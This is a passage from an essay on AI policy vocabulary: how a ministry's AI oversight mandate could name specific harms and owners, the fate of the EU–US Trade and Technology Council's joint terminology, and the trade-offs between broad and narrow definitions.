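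With the definitions from the joint EU–US vocabulary, the mandate might become:

> The unit will make sure that the ministry's AI systems do not endanger life, health, property or the environment under conditions it defines. It will protect the systems' confidentiality, integrity and availability. It will also make sure that they are lawful, ethical and robust.

The unit now has to state the conditions under which each system should be safe, as an engineer would. Bias falls mainly under "trustworthy", because the vocabulary's full definition of that term includes fairness. But the new version doesn't set a pass mark or settle whether a claimant who wrongly loses a payment has suffered damage to "property", and "ethical" is as vague as before.

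A version that names the harm, the cause and the person responsible might read:

> Every three months, the head of fraud prevention will measure how often the fraud-checking model flags honest claimants. If the rate is above 5% for either native English speakers or other claimants, the head will suspend the model. Every six months, the head of cyber security will test whether outsiders can use the model to read or change claimants' records.

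The 5% figure is invented, and choosing a real one would probably cause an argument. That is an advantage, because the ministry would have the argument before the model harmed anyone. An auditor could check whether both people had done their jobs, and nobody would need to classify the work as safety, ethics or security.

However, this mandate no longer covers a chatbot that gives claimants bad advice. The ministry could fix that by adding a broad sentence, such as "The ministry's most senior official will decide within two weeks who deals with any other harm from its AI." A vague word is useful here because it covers whatever the specific duties leave out.

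### What happened to the EU–US vocabulary

The joint vocabulary came from the Trade and Technology Council, which the EU and the United States set up in 2021 to cooperate on new technology. A group of the council's experts compared European and American definitions of each term, then chose one or combined them. By May 2023 they had agreed on 65 terms.

For "safety", the European side started with the 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, which is about accidents in machine learning. The American side offered an ISO definition about danger to life, health, property and the environment. Experts from both sides formally agreed on the ISO definition, which is close to what engineers mean by the word. They defined "security" as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, which leaves out much of what politicians mean by it.

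The experts set aside 41 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "harm", "risk", "incident" and "misuse", because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. It was sensible not to interfere with legislation, but these are the terms officials most need when they divide up responsibilities.

The group then asked outsiders for comments and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus, though it may also mean that few people cared about those terms. In the April 2024 second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council amended 24 terms and added 13. It defined "AI system" using the OECD's wording, but the contents list has no entry for harm, risk, incident or misuse.

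The vocabulary had some use. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, an American agency that advises on communications policy, cites the vocabulary's definition of accountability. But the council did not remain active much longer. *Trade and Technology Council’s Future in Question under Trump* (Wójtowicz, 2025) describes its successes as limited, and two months later a French think tank called it "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank* (2025).

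In December 2023, a NIST official said it was "difficult, but really important" for people to understand terms such as "bias" in the same way, according to Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023). The joint vocabulary defined harmful AI bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes, for instance by disadvantaging some groups. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" focused instead on ideological slant.

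The experts agreed on mostly technical terms, but their agreement could not make the next government use them, and they had never claimed it would. They wrote that they were not aiming for complete harmonisation, and their document had no legal force. Better definitions would probably not have changed the outcome, because the council depended on political support that disappeared.

### Should the words stay broad?

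Broad terms help people with different worries work together, as Wang argued about "AI safety". They can also be good enough for policy. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that people make environmental policy even though they disagree about the exact boundaries of "the environment". But many environmental rules use narrower terms so that people know what to do. They set limits on particular pollutants, which a factory can measure.

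A coalition might also break up if its members learned too early how much they disagreed. They may have no reason to find out if they only want to sign a joint statement. But if they plan to share a budget, they will find out anyway when they have to spend it, and by then they may have hired the wrong people.

Fixed definitions also go out of date quickly. The ISO vocabulary came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. The standards bodies registered a project to add generative AI in October 2023, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2024). The European version is due in March 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). The Pentagon's lexicon still cites President Biden's revoked order for its definition of AI red-teaming.

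Even a definition that stays current can leave a loophole. In the 1960s, the Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

The best way to keep definitions from going out of date is to define harms instead of technology where possible. "A claimant wrongly lost a payment" will still mean the same thing in a few years, when the meaning of "generative AI" may have changed. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* similarly concludes that regulators usually do better to focus on what AI can do and how it affects society. But defining harms isn't enough, because a law also has to identify the systems it covers before they have harmed anyone.

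The people who write definitions may also benefit from them, because a company has an advantage if official categories match its products. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations, including more security standards and specifications for red-teaming, could expand the market for Irregular's services. They don't list the taxonomy among these, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco, include a plan for standardisation in the company's framework for AI safety and security. Nothing suggests that either group acted improperly.

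Public comment only partly prevents powerful people from controlling what a term means. The experts behind the EU–US vocabulary paid special attention to proposals backed by authoritative references, which probably favoured organisations with research staff over, say, a small charity for benefits claimants. But when a term is left undefined, the developer or official who applies it decides what it means, often in private. The charity can at least object to a published definition.

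The Center for AI Policy made the simplest objection when Britain renamed its institute. It said it was "not worth wasting time debating nomenclature" if the United States wanted to copy the new name, and cared more that the American institute should continue to deal with both misuse and technical failures. This is a good argument against months of debate over what to call a testing body, especially since Britain's institute kept studying loss of control under its new name. But someone still has to write into the mandate that the institute covers misuse and technical failures. The Center's own complaint about the British list suggests it also thought scope was worth arguing about.
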